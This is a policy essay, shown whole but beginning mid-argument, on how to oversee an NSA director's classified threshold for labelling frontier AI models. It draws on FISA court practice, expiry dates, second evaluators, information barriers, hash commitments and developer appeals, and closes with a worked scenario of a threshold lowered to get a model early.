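The judges changed or refused 39 percent of the government's initial requests. The figures don't measure how much the changes mattered, since a corrected date and a dropped target each count as one modification. Still, a secret reviewer with the power to refuse evidently gets the government to revise its requests, but the officials the NSA director consults don't have that power.

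In 2015 Congress added outside advocates to the foreign intelligence surveillance courts. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the judge is supposed to appoint a cleared expert to argue points the government might leave out, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. The courts must publish the advocates' names and the number of times judges declined to appoint one, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, so the public could see if judges refused often.

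The court has been least effective at discovering what the NSA did after getting permission. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton learned that the agency had been checking Americans' phone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the court's standard of suspicion. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that another programme had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He noted that the government had now admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme three times in under three years.

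In both cases the court learned of the problem because the government reported it. The judges had seen only the NSA's descriptions of its programmes. The court similarly relied on the FBI's account when it four times approved a wiretap of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later went through the FBI's files and in 2019 reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Anyone who reviews the AI threshold would likewise need the raw scores, because a summary from the director could have similar omissions.

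The public usually has to wait to see the court's rulings. The court renewed one large surveillance programme on March 18, 2025, and the government released the approval on September 12, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The government took almost two years to release the 2011 opinion, and did so only after Snowden's disclosures. A six-month delay would be tolerable for the AI benchmark, but after two years the models in question would be obsolete.

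The comparison with surveillance courts makes the case of the NSA's critics look stronger than it is in one respect. Surveillance judges do ordinary judicial work when they apply a legal standard to a named target, but few judges could say whether 50 or 60 is the right score on a hacking test. The parts of the court process worth copying are the early draft, the second voice and the published statistics.

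### Published summaries and logged reasons

*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that broadly welcomed the order. Rosen called for the government to balance transparency, congressional oversight and national security when it defines covered models, but did not specify where that balance should lie.

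A yearly unclassified summary would be a reasonable start, and Hickok's complaint implies one. It could report how many models were tested, how many were covered, how many times the threshold or the test changed, and how long the government had access on average. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an exact count might reveal which company had a covered model. The Justice Department handles a similar problem by reporting ranges, and told Congress that the court's orders had targeted "between 500 and 999" people for electronic surveillance. Ranges that wide would be useless for AI models, but "one to three" might work. A summary would show if the label covered almost every model or almost none, but it wouldn't show the motive for a single decision.

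The director would need to write down the reasons for each individual decision when making it. Government bodies routinely do this when they expect a court to review them. Each entry would record the threshold, the version of the test, the model's score, the advice of the other officials, and whether the NSA's hackers had asked for the model. The last item is the most important and the most likely to be left out. The director could still write a dishonest entry, but an inspector could compare it with emails from the same week.

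Cryptography can keep anyone from secretly rewriting the log later. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character produces a completely different fingerprint. The NSA could publish the fingerprint of its classified threshold document every month. An inspector who opened the file two years later could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had changed the document. The agency would have to add a long random number to the file each time, because otherwise an outsider who guessed the wording could try every threshold from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. With the random number included, the published fingerprint, which cryptographers call a commitment, would reveal nothing secret.

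### Expiry dates

Congress often gives surveillance powers an end date so that it has to debate them again. Section 702, the law that lets the NSA and other agencies collect the messages of foreigners overseas without a warrant, was due to expire in April 2026. In March the FBI told two senators that its searches of Americans' data under the law had risen about 35 percent in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Lawmakers therefore had the figure while they could still change the law, although the White House wanted it extended without changes.

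Some powers lapse, as a broad power to obtain business records did in March 2020. The rules then went back to a narrower version from 1998, under which the government made only three applications in 2025.

Applied to AI, the same device would end the threshold after, say, six months unless the director justified it again. That suits a field where sensible thresholds soon go out of date. But if the threshold lapsed by accident, dangerous models would go unreviewed, so the old one would have to stay in force for a few weeks while officials debated renewal. Renewal could also become a formality if the committees had no scores to look at.

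### A second evaluator

Theo Bearman of IAPS noted that the benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators and suggested letting qualified outside organisations test the models. Bearman mainly worried that the government couldn't keep up with the number of new models, but a second team of testers would also make it harder for the NSA to misjudge a model, deliberately or not.

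For this to work as a check, the second team would need clearances, the same access to the model and a right to disagree in writing. American intelligence agencies already allow written dissents in their joint estimates. In 2002 the State Department's analysts used one to dispute claims that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They turned out to be right, but their dissent did not prevent the war. A dissent about an AI model would do more good if it went automatically to the intelligence committees.

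The Senate bill would have the NSA's AI security centre offer private and academic researchers a test-bed, including for testing models before release. That would supply some of the computers and expertise. But a team that needs the NSA's equipment and permission to do its work might hesitate to accuse the agency of bias.

The second team would be best at catching a wrong score or a test that had become easier unnoticed. It would be less useful for catching a threshold chosen to suit the agency, because there is no correct threshold to compare it with.

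### Separating the testers from the hackers

Banks that both advise companies and trade their shares use internal barriers to stop the advisers from passing secrets to the traders. The NSA could use the same kind of barrier in model testing. Its hackers could advise on which tasks to include, since their experience is the reason for involving the agency. But they would not see the model, its results or the flaws it found until the developer had released it.

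The barrier would have a gap at the top, because Rudd is in charge of both sides. Staff also move between jobs and remember what they learned. Banks have the same problems, and they have outside regulators who can fine them.

The order already calls for "use" requirements on borrowed models but doesn't specify them. A simple rule would let testers use a model only to measure it and to find flaws so they can be fixed. This would still allow the defensive work that Bearman wants the government to do during the 30 days. The developer could enforce the rule by hosting the model itself and logging the testers' requests, or by suing under the access agreement. Bearman also favours longer access, because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Without a rule on use, longer access would also give testers more time to use the model for hacking.

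Flaws need their own rule because someone can easily carry a note describing one past any barrier. The VEP rules are only presidential policy, so a president can rewrite them in secret. In 2017, five days after WannaCry struck, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed the PATCH Act, which would have put the review board into law with the Secretary of Homeland Security as its chair, but it never passed. A new version could require that flaws found with a borrowed model go to the board, regardless of any confidentiality agreement with the developer. The board would still see only the flaws that somebody submitted, so an inspector would have to compare its records with the testers' logs to find any that were withheld.

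### An appeal for developers

Export licensing and many other government schemes let a company ask a second official to reconsider a decision. An AI developer could have ten days to contest the label before a small panel from outside the NSA, and a cleared employee could examine the scores. An appeal like this would catch mistakes such as a test run with the wrong software.

An appeals panel would not catch much bias. A developer has no reason to appeal if the NSA decides that a dangerous model is not covered, since it can then release the model without interruption. A developer that hopes to sell to the government may accept an unfair label. The appeals would come mostly from companies that disliked the label and could risk a dispute with the agency, and would push the panel towards leniency.

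### A threshold lowered at the right moment

Suppose the threshold is 60 points out of 100. In February, a company tells the NSA that its next model is nearly ready and will probably score about 55. The agency's hackers want the model. On March 1 the director lowers the threshold to 50, citing a growing danger from criminals. On March 25 officials tell the company that the model is covered, and the government gets access on April 1. Trusted partners get access on May 1 and the public on June 1. Without the change, the NSA would have waited until June 1, so it gets the model 61 days earlier.

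The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the classified threshold gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. Defense One quoted the agency's deputy director as wanting "all the models". But the threat from criminals may also be real.

| Check | When it could reveal the change | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with other officials (exists) | Before March 1 | The new threshold, perhaps not the hackers' interest |
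| Notice to the committees within 48 hours | March 3 | The new threshold and the official reason |
| Second evaluator | Early March | Which existing models the change affects |
| Developer's own records (exist) | March 25 | A label that an earlier, similar model didn't get |
| NSA inspector general (exists) | Months later, or sooner if a tester complains | The hackers' request, if anyone wrote it down |
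| Six-month expiry | September 1 | Whether the stated reason still holds |
| Yearly summary | Up to a year later | One change and one more covered model |
| GAO audit or freedom of information lawsuit (exist) | Probably after the model's release | Dates and procedures |

With only the existing checks, the officials the director has to consult are the most likely to notice the change before April, and they can't stop it. The committees might hear of it at their next briefing or never. The privacy board has no role, and a court would have nothing to review unless the company sued.

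The second evaluator could run the most useful test, which is to check models already on sale against the new threshold. Suppose four of them scored 51, 53, 56 and 58. If the director believes that 50 points is dangerous, all four should get the label along with the new model. Labelling only the new model would be hard to explain. If the director labels all five, the evaluator will know that the new rule is consistent, but not why it was introduced in March.

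If the director cited attacks in which criminals had used a model scoring 52, an inspector could use the log to check whether reports of those attacks existed before the company's call in February. The inspector could also tell from the recorded version of the test whether the director had made the test easier instead.

The internal barrier and the limits on use wouldn't detect anything on March 1, but they would make the manoeuvre less rewarding because the agency's hackers couldn't access the model or its findings before June.

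A delay would prevent the manoeuvre more directly. Federal agencies normally have to wait at least 30 days between publishing a new rule and enforcing it. If changes to the AI threshold took effect after 90 days, the director's March 1 decision would not apply until May 30, and the company would have no reason to hand over its model in April. The agency could still act earlier if it knew about the model earlier, as it might when a company's engineers work in the agency's offices.

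The delay would be dangerous if the criminals were real, so the rule would need an emergency exception. Requiring a second signature would keep the NSA's director from using it alone. The natural choice is the director of CISA, who is responsible for protecting the hospitals and banks the criminals would attack. If CISA's director refused to sign, the model would come out on schedule, and the NSA could buy it in June.
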